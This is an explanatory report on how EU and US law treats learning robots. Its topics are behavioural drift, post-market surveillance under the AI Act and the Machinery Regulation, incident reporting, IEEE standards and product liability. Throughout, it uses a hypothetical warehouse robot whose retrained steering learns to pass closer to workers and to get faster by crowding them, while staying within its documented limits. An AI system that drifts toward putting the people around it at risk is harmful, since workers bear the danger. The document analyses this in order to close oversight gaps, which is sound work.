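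Fleet updates fall between the two readings. Each version of the warehouse robot's controller is frozen while it runs, and the maker changes it, so it could be argued that the controller does not evolve itself. Yet a controller that gets new weights every Monday, trained on the fleet's own experience, is hardly "fully trained". The narrow reading makes most sense if it is applied to the whole arrangement, including the retraining on the maker's servers. Otherwise a maker could avoid outside assessment by moving the learning off the robot.

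The European Commission has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of official guidance on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. In October, the editorial group had reported that its drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval. The complete official guide is due by the end of the year, but it will not be legally binding.

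### When an outside body must assess the robot

The dispute matters only for learned software that ensures a safety function. The warehouse robot's scanner contains no machine learning. Its steering and grasping components do, but they are there to move goods, so neither reading would require outside assessment of them on this ground. The result changes if the maker replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people:

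| Network that detects people | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, built in by the robot's maker | The maker can probably assess it | Outside assessment |
| Retrained weekly from fleet data | Unclear | Outside assessment |
| Keeps learning on the robot | Outside assessment | Outside assessment |

If a supplier sells the camera separately, the dispute matters less. Devices that detect people are on a second list. Under the procedure in the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), makers can assess products on that list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says in its article *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation are not yet available. So for now, even a camera that no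 longer learns may need assessment by a notified body. A robot maker that buys a camera with the right certificate does not need another outside assessment merely because it has built the camera into a robot.

An AI safety component generally counts as high-risk only if the product law requires outside assessment. Under this reading, a frozen network that falls outside the "self-evolving" category may therefore also be exempt from the machinery requirements due by August 2028, unless something else triggers outside assessment.

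Where assessment is compulsory, the maker can choose to have a type examined, its full quality system approved, or each unit verified. If a machine has a built-in self-evolving system, only that system needs this assessment, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The rest of the robot follows its ordinary procedure.

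A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, during which a network retrained weekly would go through about 260 versions. A certificate based on one of them would soon describe little of what was in use. Approval of the quality system looks more suitable, because the notified body can examine how the maker tests and releases each version. The notified bodies' sheets also include advice to check such systems against the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but that advice predates the July 2026 amendments and will need revising.

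### How a UK expert group judges drift

None of these legal definitions gives an engineer a way to rank one drift against another. Rotalinti and colleagues report the consensus of a working group that tried to do this for medical AI. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency hosted the group, which included regulators, clinicians, data scientists and people from industry. They assess drift by four characteristics:

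- **Velocity:** how fast performance or data are changing, and in which direction. Gradual drift might take five to ten years, and abrupt drift days or weeks.
- **Magnitude:** how far the change goes, measured against thresholds set in advance.
- **Cause:** for example, different patients, new equipment or a revised diagnosis.
- **Impact:** the possible harm to patients, along with legal, ethical and practical consequences.

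A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system may justify suspending it and notifying the authorities, while a small, slow drift in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next planned maintenance. A large statistical change can be clinically irrelevant, and a small one can be serious where the stakes are high, so the size of the drift is not enough to determine the response. Unexpected improvements also deserve scrutiny. The group gives no universal figures because acceptable risk depends on the device's purpose.

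Most of this applies to robots. Suppose one update brings the warehouse robot 12 cm closer to people. The change is abrupt, exceeds the 5 cm tolerance, comes from the training data and leaves pickers less room if they stumble, so the maker should withdraw the update at once. If moved shelves bring the robot 2 cm closer at one quiet corner, the maker can leave the change until the next review. The advice on improvements also applies to the robot that gets faster by crowding people.

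The time scales used for diagnostic systems do not suit warehouse robots. Five years would be a long time in such a robot's life, and weekly updates can cause abrupt drift 52 times a year. A clinician can often question a diagnostic system's output before acting on it, but a robot's output is the movement itself. However, a robot's scanner measures a close pass immediately, while the harm from a wrong diagnosis may take years to appear.

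Rotalinti and colleagues mostly measure accuracy, calibration and shifts in data, so a robot maker would also have to measure distance, speed and force. They allow thresholds to change as the consequences of drift become clearer, which is reasonable if someone records why. But in their illustration of successive drifts, each intervention resets the measured drift to zero. For a robot, that is safe only if the intervention restores the accepted behaviour. Otherwise the reset moves the baseline, and gradual drift can go unnoticed.

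Drift can also be significant on the group's test even if nobody has modified the product. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system whose AI model stayed the same while a software update to the mammography equipment changed the images. The rate at which the system recalled women for further tests tripled. A change control plan for the AI model would not have covered that update. Similarly, a warehouse robot's maker does not control when a customer moves the shelves.

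## Post-market surveillance: who must watch and report

The warehouse robot's maker can't stop a customer from moving the shelves, but it can find out afterwards that its robots are passing closer to people there. EU law divides the monitoring of a robot after sale between the maker, public authorities and the employer who uses it. The names for these activities are easy to confuse.

### Maker, authority and employer

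The maker is responsible for post-market surveillance. It gathers and reviews information about its products in use, such as recorded distances, pickers' complaints and repair reports, so that it can correct a fault across the whole fleet. The AI Act's term for this is post-market monitoring.

Market surveillance, as distinct from post-market surveillance, is the job of public authorities. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, they can demand documents, examine embedded software, inspect premises without warning, buy samples under a cover identity and order a recall. They have so many products to check that an inspector is far more likely to look at a robot after an accident than to track its passing distances from week to week.

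The employer has a separate duty to keep work equipment safe throughout its working life, under Directive 2009/104/EC and the national laws implementing it. If safety depends on how a machine is installed, a competent person must inspect it after installation and again after a move to a new site. Equipment that can deteriorate dangerously needs periodic inspections, plus special ones after exceptional events such as modification work or an accident. It is unclear whether an overnight software update counts as modification work in this sense, because it changes the robot but may happen too routinely to be an exceptional event.

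Post-market surveillance depends on people sharing information, because no one starts with all of it. The warehouse manager knows when the shelves moved, the maker has distance data from 200 robots, and the authority can order a recall but may have neither piece of information.

### Article 72: monitoring over the system's lifetime

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its maker, to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, record and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so it can't just wait for complaints. The data may come from customers or other sources, but must allow the provider to judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's high-risk requirements, such as risk management, accuracy, robustness and human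 oversight.

Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interaction with other AI systems. If robots from two makers share an aisle, each might learn to rely on the other to give way, and neither maker would discover this by testing its own robot alone.

The provider must write a monitoring plan before the system goes on sale, because the plan is part of the technical documentation. If another EU law already requires such a plan, as the medical devices Regulation does for surgical robots, the provider may add the AI Act's elements to it.

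Article 72 concerns continued compliance rather than change itself. If a surgical robot's stitches gradually tighten but stay within the declared range, its maker could record that the robot still complies and do nothing more.

The original article required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. In July 2026 the European Union replaced this with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to give providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance is due only three months before the duties begin for sensitive uses such as biometric identification, so providers of those systems would be unwise to wait for it. For AI in regulated products such as surgical robots, the duties begin eleven months after the guidance is due.

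### What Spain's guideline puts in a plan

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to these plans. It is not legally binding, and its December 2025 revision reproduces the pre-amendment text of Article 72. The worked examples are a system that selects staff for promotion and a smart insulin pump, but most of the guide's structure also suits a plan for a robot.

The basic unit is the indicator, which AESIA defines as a measurement with an acceptable range and a known consequence if the value leaves that range. A blood-sugar reading of 115 mg/dL is only data. It becomes an indicator once somebody has set a range of 70 to 99 and decided that a higher reading calls for a closer look at the patient. A plan for the warehouse robot might contain these entries:

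| Element of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Indicators, with ranges and linked risks | Average passing distance at blind corners, 75 to 85 cm; below this, a picker who stumbles has less room |
| Data capture and storage | Each robot sends daily averages over a secure link, and the maker keeps them for the robot's life |
| Alerts and a screen for supervisors | A message to the safety engineer on duty when an indicator leaves its range |
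| Periodic tests | A robot drives past a dummy at a real corner every month |
| Draft incident report | Abnormal behaviour, start date, number of robots affected, settings, actions so far |
| Training | Shift leaders learn to recognise tight cornering and report it |
| Independent assessment, if possible | An outside engineer reviews the records once a year |

AESIA distinguishes continuous monitoring, meant to catch abrupt changes, from periodic tests, meant to catch gradual ones. In the insulin example, the pump jumps from about 45 predictions a minute to 3,640, which triggers an automatic alert. The employee promotion system needs periodic tests because nobody can tell at once whether it chose the right person. The agency recommends having human resources staff assess a control group of employees without the system, then comparing the results.

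The advice to keep a history of results is particularly useful for detecting drift. If successive tests show accuracy of 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% against a minimum of 98%, every test passes even though performance is falling. AESIA also advises special care when results improve but nobody has changed the system. A warehouse manager could apply this to an unexplained rise in picks per hour.

A robot maker shouldn't copy the guide's list of indicators unchanged, because it includes prediction times, error rates, memory use and failed logins but no distances or forces. AESIA calls most of the list a minimum and expects providers to choose indicators based on their own risk assessment. The maker also needs to set the acceptable ranges carefully. If it accepted any passing distance above the robot's 50 cm minimum, a change from 80 to 54 cm would raise no alert. A range around the accepted baseline,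 as in the table, would catch it.

Deployers, the organisations using a system, also have duties. According to AESIA, they must notify the provider if the system's behaviour changes abnormally relative to the instructions for use. If they can't reach the provider, AESIA tells them to make the necessary changes themselves and suspend use. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the authority as well as the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, a deployer that can't reach the provider must file the provider's report itself.

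### Article 73: serious incidents

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction or other failure leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
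- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The period can also start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a deployer that takes a week to tell the provider may use up about half of the 15 days. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

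After reporting, the provider must investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. That restriction applies to changes made as part of the investigation, but a routine update could destroy the same evidence. With weekly releases, a robot would receive at least two new controllers within the 15 days. A careful maker would stop updating the robot after an incident and keep a copy of everything on it.

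The July 2026 amendments did not change the text of Article 73, but they added a rule that reports on certain systems go to the European Commission's AI Office. These are mainly systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. National authorities remain responsible for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission has issued draft guidance on serious incidents, with a proposed reporting template. The reporting duty starts on the same dates as the AI Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

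Article 73 adds little for surgical robots, because it requires their makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries fall under the medical devices Regulation, which has a lower threshold. That Regulation counts an incident as serious if it "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health, so a near miss can count.

### What applies to machinery now

For AI that is high-risk only because of its role in machinery, monitoring and incident reporting depend on requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management (Article 17), logs (Article 19), monitoring (Article 72) and serious incidents (Article 73). The Commission will add them through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or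 the Council can block. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) expects the new machinery rules to include monitoring and incident reporting.

The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. Once it adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by two more. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. Makers would then have four months to prepare for rules that Parliament or the Council could still reject.

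Monitoring a fleet and reporting to an authority within 15 days are tasks for a company, so they don't fit well into Annex III, which sets rules for design and construction. The Commission can easily require a robot to record and transmit the right data, but turning a reporting deadline into a design requirement will be harder.

Even a well-written act may not address the warehouse robot's problem, because it will cover only high-risk AI. A neural network that detects people could count as high-risk, but the steering component probably won't. The maker might then have a legal duty to monitor the component that makes the robot stop for people, but no comparable duty to monitor the steering component, which learned to crowd them.

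Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 already requires the business responsible for a product in the EU to tell the authorities if it has reason to believe the product presents a risk. From 20 January 2027, Article 10 of the Machinery Regulation will also require manufacturers, where the risks make it appropriate, to test samples of machines already on the market, investigate, keep distributors informed and, if necessary, keep a register of complaints, non-conforming machines and recalls.

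If a machine breaches the Regulation and presents a risk to health or safety, the maker must correct, withdraw or recall it and immediately inform the authorities in every member state where it made the machine available.

Article 10 is much less demanding than Article 72. It requires no monitoring plan or continuous data collection, and the maker initially decides how much testing is appropriate. Regular testing is clearly appropriate for a robot that gets a new controller every week. The duty to inform authorities also applies only if the robot breaches the Regulation, so an accident does not trigger it if the maker concludes that the robot conformed.

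### The trade unions' objection

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime. Ståhl and Romani (2026) present its case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, where they describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

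Ståhl and Romani argue that workers' protection is uncertain until the new requirements arrive, because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Makers can rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. They add that the AI Act already let makers avoid duplicate paperwork, for example by combining their risk and quality procedures under both laws.

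Lawmakers justified the move by citing the specific nature of machinery and possible overlaps between the two regulations. They required a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and set the August 2028 date expressly to avoid a legal gap. EUROGIP says the practical benefit is that a maker should not have to assess an AI safety component under one regulation and then the complete machine under the other. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but cautions that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain.

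The lawmakers have the stronger argument on timing. The same amendments postponed the AI Act's duties for all AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery makers would have had no such duties before then even if machinery had stayed in the direct regime. Ståhl and Romani also go too far when they say the Machinery Regulation lacks equivalent obligations, since it restricts what a machine may learn to change and requires some self-evolving machines to record safety decisions.

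Their objection is stronger for the period after August 2028. The duties would have started automatically under the AI Act, but for machinery they will exist only if the Commission writes them and neither Parliament nor the Council objects. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI, and that only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Ståhl and Romani's request for a timetable with milestones therefore seems reasonable.

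The two sides had already disagreed about outside assessment of AI safety functions. The *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* complains that uncertainty about which products need outside assessment can affect the choice of a machine's basic architecture. ETUC opposed an industry request for a delay, expecting that a delay would cause more uncertainty and, most likely, machines that do not comply with the rules.

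Even if the AI Act had applied directly, the forklift incident would probably have fallen below the reporting threshold in Article 73, because nobody was hurt.

### Reporting duties in the United States

In the United States, reporting duties depend on where the robot works. The maker of a surgical robot must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* explains. A malfunction that injured no one must still be reported if it would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it recurred. The maker usually has 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

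The Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, importers, distributors and retailers of household robots to report potentially dangerous ones to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. They must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a robot has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This applies even if nobody has been hurt.

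For a warehouse robot, the employer has the main duty to report. The general rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to report a worker's death within eight hours, and an in-patient hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. The rule does not require them to tell the robot's maker, so the maker could remain unaware of an injury reported to the government.

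### Drift that nobody has to report

In the earlier example, the warehouse robots' near misses rise by half, although every robot keeps at least 50 cm from people and nobody gets hurt. Similarly, a surgical robot's stitches could become tighter but stay within specification. The table shows one way such changes could escape each duty.

| Duty | What triggers it | Why drift may not |
|---|---|---|
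| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm or another listed result | No such result has occurred |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 10 | A machine that breaches the rules and presents a risk | The maker judges that the robot still conforms |
| EU medical devices Regulation, serious incidents | An incident that led, or might have led, to serious harm | The maker sees no malfunction or deterioration |
| EU medical devices Regulation, trends | A significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk | No single event counts as an incident |
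| EU employers' accident records, Directive 89/391/EEC | An accident that keeps a worker off for more than three working days | There has been no accident |
| US medical devices | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | The robot performs within specification |
| US consumer products | A possible substantial hazard or an unreasonable risk | The company considers the risk reasonable |
| US workplaces | Death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Nobody has been hurt |

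Several of these duties can apply before anyone is injured, but only once someone decides that the robot is defective, non-conforming or unreasonably risky. If the robot drifts gradually but stays within its documented limits, the maker can honestly decide that it is none of these.

Waiting for injuries is a slow way to detect drift. Suppose there is one serious injury for every 100,000 near misses (an invented figure). A fleet of 200 robots with 80 near misses a day then has about a 75% chance of going a year without a serious injury. If drift raises the number to 120 a day, the chance is still about 65%. An authority that receives only injury reports would therefore probably receive none during the first year, whereas the maker could see the rise in near misses within a day or two.

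The trend rule for medical devices, which has no equivalent for machinery, comes closest to covering this kind of change. It requires the maker to report when less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe, if the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. The maker specifies in its surveillance plan how it will identify such a rise.

### IEEE P3191 and a possible version for robots

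IEEE's P3191 project is meant to connect routine performance monitoring with post-market surveillance. It began in 2022 as the *Recommended Practice for Performance Monitoring of Machine Learning-enabled Medical Device*. The planned framework for tracking a device's performance in clinical use would supply information for surveillance, technical vigilance and product changes. A manufacturer could then use the same measurements to notice a decline, decide whether to report it and justify an update.

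In September 2025 IEEE authorised a revised project, the *Standard for Post-Market Surveillance of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The project now focuses on surveillance and will produce a standard with requirements instead of a recommended practice. The standard will add metrics, methods and procedures for devices that use machine learning to the existing surveillance framework for medical devices.

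The project is now joint with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), under the number 63685. IEC's project record, *Post-market surveillance of machine learning-enabled medical devices*, dates the committee draft 3 April 2026. The German standards body DIN's *Post-market surveillance of machine learning-enabled medical device* lists a planned German edition. Makers have no finished standard to follow yet, but they can already use BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, which gives guidance on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, including model drift, continuous learning and monitoring after production.

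A version for robots could not simply replace "patient" with "picker". P3191 builds on an established system of surveillance plans and incident reports, which industrial machinery lacks. A robot standard would have to require a plan in the first place, and it would need some content of its own:

- **Physical measures.** Makers would record distance, force and speed, and compare them with the baseline.
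- **A common definition of a near miss.** If one maker counts passes below 60 cm and another counts those below 40, nobody can compare their robots. Makers would also have to report a rate per encounter instead of a total.
- **Information from customers.** The maker needs to know when a site changes its layout, floor or staffing. It also needs a way to receive this without collecting a record of each worker's movements.
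- **Results by software version.** Makers would analyse each release separately, as well as the running total since acceptance.
- **A trend that triggers a report.** The standard would state how large and how lasting a rise must be before the maker tells customers or an authority.

The last item needs different figures for fleets of different sizes. Suppose the trigger is a weekly near-miss count 25% above normal. A fleet of 200 robots with 80 near misses a day expects 560 a week, and if the events are independent, chance typically moves that total by about 24. Reaching the trigger of 700 would take a rise almost six times as large, which would hardly ever happen by chance. A site with ten robots and the same rate per robot expects only 28 a week and would reach its trigger of 35 by chance roughly one week in nine. A standard could therefore have small sites count over eight weeks instead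 of one. The ten-robot site would then expect 224 near misses, and a 25% rise would be nearly four times the typical variation.

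## Whether following the guidance satisfies the law

A robot maker need not wait for such a standard. It could already keep the logs described in IEEE 7001, design its fail-safe mechanisms to IEEE 7009 and borrow ideas from the medical project P3191, then add the verification guide P2817 when IEEE publishes it. Its managers might reason like this:

IEEE guidance explains how to monitor a learning robot. The law requires monitoring and records. So a maker that follows the guidance complies with the law.

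IEEE's guidance only partly covers behavioural drift in learning robots. A log can reach the highest level of IEEE 7001 without recording which controller was running, the public description of IEEE 7009 does not mention learning, P2817 is unfinished, and P3191 concerns medical devices. A maker could follow all four and still have no figure for how much closer to a picker its robot can safely move.

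The legal duties also have gaps. For example, the AI Act's duty of continuous monitoring will apply to machinery only through rules that the European Commission has yet to write, and those rules will probably not cover the warehouse robot's steering.

Even if the guidance and the legal duties were both complete, following the guidance would not necessarily satisfy the law, because two documents can cover the same subject but set different requirements. The guidance would also have to cover everything the law requires. The law itself presumes a version of this for certain European standards, but a maker relying on IEEE documents has to prove it for each legal requirement.

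### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Union's Machinery Regulation takes its definition of a harmonised standard from Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012. Under that law, one of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) must adopt the standard at the Commission's request. The Commission must then publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, likewise says that only publication there brings a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

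IEEE is not one of the three European bodies, so an IEEE document cannot create the presumption, however good it is. An ISO or IEC document can do so only after a European body adopts it and the Commission cites it. Nannini and colleagues warn that companies routinely misunderstand this. They give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a popular AI management standard that covers risks to the organisation using it, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people outside the organisation.

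EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete the European route. The European Parliament's research service dates the Commission's request to May 2023. A draft went out for comment in October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates adoption to 12 July and the reference in the Official Journal to 14 October. The process took about 41 months from request to legal effect, and the warehouse robot would have received almost 180 new controllers in that time.

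Each harmonised AI standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the presumption covers only the requirements in that annex. If a standard dealt with braking but not with passing distance, a maker that followed it would still have to prove that its robot passes people safely. An authority can also act against a dangerous robot that meets every applicable standard.

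Harmonised standards are also voluntary. A maker that doesn't follow them can show directly that its robot meets the law, and IEEE's work can help it do so.

### What IEEE documents can do

The Machinery Regulation defines a technical specification as a document that prescribes technical requirements for a product. IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 fit this definition reasonably well because they contain requirements, while a guide such as P2817 fits it badly. A maker can cite any of them in its technical documentation, but the citation is useful only if it explains which legal requirement the document helps to meet. An inspector has nothing to check in the statement "We follow IEEE 7001", but can check whether the maker logs sensor readings and decisions at level 3 for investigators and adds the version of every component to each entry.

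IEEE documents also help to show the state of the art, meaning what competent makers could do at the time. The Machinery Regulation takes the state of the art into account when its safety objectives are not fully achievable. The documents can be used as evidence against a maker too. Both published standards are free to read, so a firm that kept no record of its robots' decisions would struggle to claim that nobody knew how to specify such a record.

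The content of IEEE standards can move into standards with more legal force, as P3191's may through its joint project with IEC. If a robot version followed the same path, and a European body adopted it at the Commission's request, the European edition would provide the presumption of conformity once the Commission cited it. A maker that had followed the IEEE original would need to check what had changed.

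Contracts are the quickest way to make IEEE guidance binding. A warehouse firm can refuse to buy a robot that falls below level 3 of IEEE 7001 for investigators. It can also set terms that appear in no IEEE document, such as a five-centimetre tolerance on passing distance or a week's notice of each update. An insurer could set similar conditions. Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are withdrawing from AI risks through broad exclusions, so good drift records might help a maker to get cover at all. If the maker breaks the contract, the warehouse firm can sue, but the pickers, who are most exposed to the robot, usually cannot because they have not signed it.

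### The European standards on quality management and logging

A quality management system is a company's set of documented procedures for designing, testing, releasing and correcting its products. EN 18286:2026, known in draft as prEN 18286, sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation that is not specific to any sector.

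The Commission asked for the standard to include post-market monitoring, and according to Nannini and colleagues, clause 9.4 of the draft that went out for comment deals with it. Other clauses require the provider to identify every essential requirement that applies to each AI system and choose how to meet each one. The draft also covers reports of serious incidents and lets a company build all this into its existing quality system.

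For the warehouse robot's maker, that would mean a written procedure for monitoring the fleet and evidence that staff follow it. The standard is unlikely to specify what they should measure, such as passing distance, because it has to suit providers of recruitment software as well as providers of robots.

The legal effect of EN 18286 is somewhat uncertain. The European Commission's standardisation request describes the AI Act's presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the standard as intended to give a presumption for Article 17, and the Commission has since cited the standard. A provider can reasonably rely on it, though a court might read the presumption more narrowly.

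EN 18286 also depends on standards that are not yet published. A provider's quality system needs a method of managing risk, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the standard on that subject was still out for comment in May 2026, and it had not been published by late October.

The unfinished standards include ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. When the quality management draft went out for comment, Smith reported that experts had agreed on the logging draft and that its ballot was a few weeks away. Nannini and colleagues describe the standard as specifying how to record a system's operation so that others can audit and trace it. It would support a broader European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A shared log format would help anyone comparing robots from different makers, but logs only preserve evidence, and someone would still have to examine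 them for trends.

To connect the guidance with the law, Nannini and colleagues propose that a provider store versioned snapshots of the system's state, continuously compare its behaviour with the behaviour assessed before sale, reassess it automatically when drift passes a set threshold, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification. They wrote about software agents, but a robot maker could adopt all of these steps. The proposal is their reading of the AI Act and the draft standards, not the text of a standard, and the provider has to choose the threshold.

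Outsiders can't easily judge whether the remaining drafts will do better, because most are confidential until they go out for comment. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission on this confidentiality in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Borrowing AI Act standards for machinery

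No harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation deals with AI yet. The European Union's July 2026 amendments therefore added a stopgap, Article 20(10), quoted in full in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. If a high-risk AI system in a machine complies with the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act, the law presumes that it meets the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". Complying with common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing, has the same effect. The presumption lasts until the Commission cites equivalent standards or adopts equivalent specifications for machinery.

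Suppose the warehouse robot detects people with a continually learning neural network instead of its laser scanner. The network then counts as high-risk. The maker follows EN 18286 and invokes Article 20(10).

For now the maker gains very little. The phrase "as regards high-risk AI systems" seems to refer to requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 and has not yet written. The maker could plausibly argue that the phrase also covers existing rules, such as the ban on learning that changes a safety setting dangerously, but this would not help much because the only AI Act standard in the Official Journal is about quality management.

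Article 20(10) becomes more useful once the new requirements apply, because EN 18286 would then correspond to requirements in force. A logging standard would too, if the Commission had cited it by then. The presumption would help the maker satisfy the outside body that assesses the network, but the maker would still need the assessment.

Article 20(10) helps with the steering component only if that component is itself high-risk, which is doubtful. It also does not mention IEEE standards. Under the amendments' recitals, the Commission should request documents that combine AI Act standards with those for particular products. Such a document would probably be more useful to robot makers than the stopgap.

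### If the robot injures someone

A maker can satisfy product-safety law and still have to compensate an injured picker, because liability comes under separate rules, which are also changing. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and software now counts as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless.

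Suppose a customer buys the warehouse robot in February 2027. A year later, an update teaches it to pass people at a distance of 54 cm instead of 80 cm. A picker trips at a blind corner, falls against the moving robot and breaks a wrist. The picker would probably have missed the robot if it had been 26 cm farther away.

Under the 1985 directive, the maker could reply that the robot was safe when sold and that the defect appeared later. The new Directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software within the maker's control, including updates that the maker supplies or authorises. The maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A court also judges the robot's safety as of the moment it left the maker's control. Because the robot was getting a new controller every week, it had not yet left the maker's control when the picker fell.

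Failing to send an update that the robot needed to stay safe can also count against the maker. A maker whose charts showed tight cornering in January, but who sent no correction until April, would find the delay hard to defend.

The Directive also requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Arguing that the robot learned the behaviour by itself would therefore be a poor defence, even if all the learning took place on the customer's premises.

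#### What compliance is worth in court

Following a standard, harmonised or not, does not prove that the robot was free of defects. A court considers product-safety requirements alongside other circumstances, such as how people could be expected to use the robot. Compliance frees the maker from liability only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect, and no law required the robot to pass at 54 cm.

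Non-compliance has a stronger effect. If the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes the robot was defective, although the maker can try to rebut this. Nannini and colleagues regard a breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirements as strong evidence of a defect, but those requirements do not apply directly to the warehouse robot.

The maker may also have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the robot was under the maker's control, though member states can exclude this defence. The test is whether the defect was discoverable, so a maker cannot rely on the defence merely because it chose not to look. A lasting shift of 26 cm, for example, has long been detectable with statistical methods.

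#### Evidence the picker can demand

The picker must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the maker complies but technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the picker shows that they are likely.

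This gives the picker much better access to the records than the Machinery Regulation does. It may also change what makers choose to keep. A claim can generally be brought up to ten years after a product goes on the market, but the log of safety decisions has to be kept for only one year. National courts will have to decide how to treat a maker that cannot disclose data because its recorder overwrote everything after eight weeks. A maker that believes its robots are safe has good reason to keep the daily averages and old controllers, because they may be its only evidence for rebutting a presumption.

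#### Retraining by the customer

If the warehouse firm instead retrains the steering without the maker's consent, the change is outside the maker's control, so the maker can probably use the defence that the defect came later. The Directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but the test for a substantial modification comes from product-safety law where that law has one. Under the Machinery Regulation's narrow test, retraining that requires no new guard is usually not substantial.

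So perhaps nobody is strictly liable for the tight cornering. The picker would then have to rely on workers' compensation, prove that the employer was careless, or argue that the maker should not have sold a robot whose steering was so easy to retrain.

### The duties side by side

The table applies the main duties to the warehouse robot as sold from 2027. It assumes that the scanner stays conventional, except where it mentions high-risk AI.

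| Duty | Legal source | Closest guidance | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker: assess foreseeable changes in behaviour before sale | Machinery Regulation, Annex III | P2817 (draft) | How far behaviour may move before the assessment no longer describes it |
| Maker: stop learning from changing safety settings dangerously | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | IEEE 7009; ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Steering that stays inside every limit but relies on the scanner more often |
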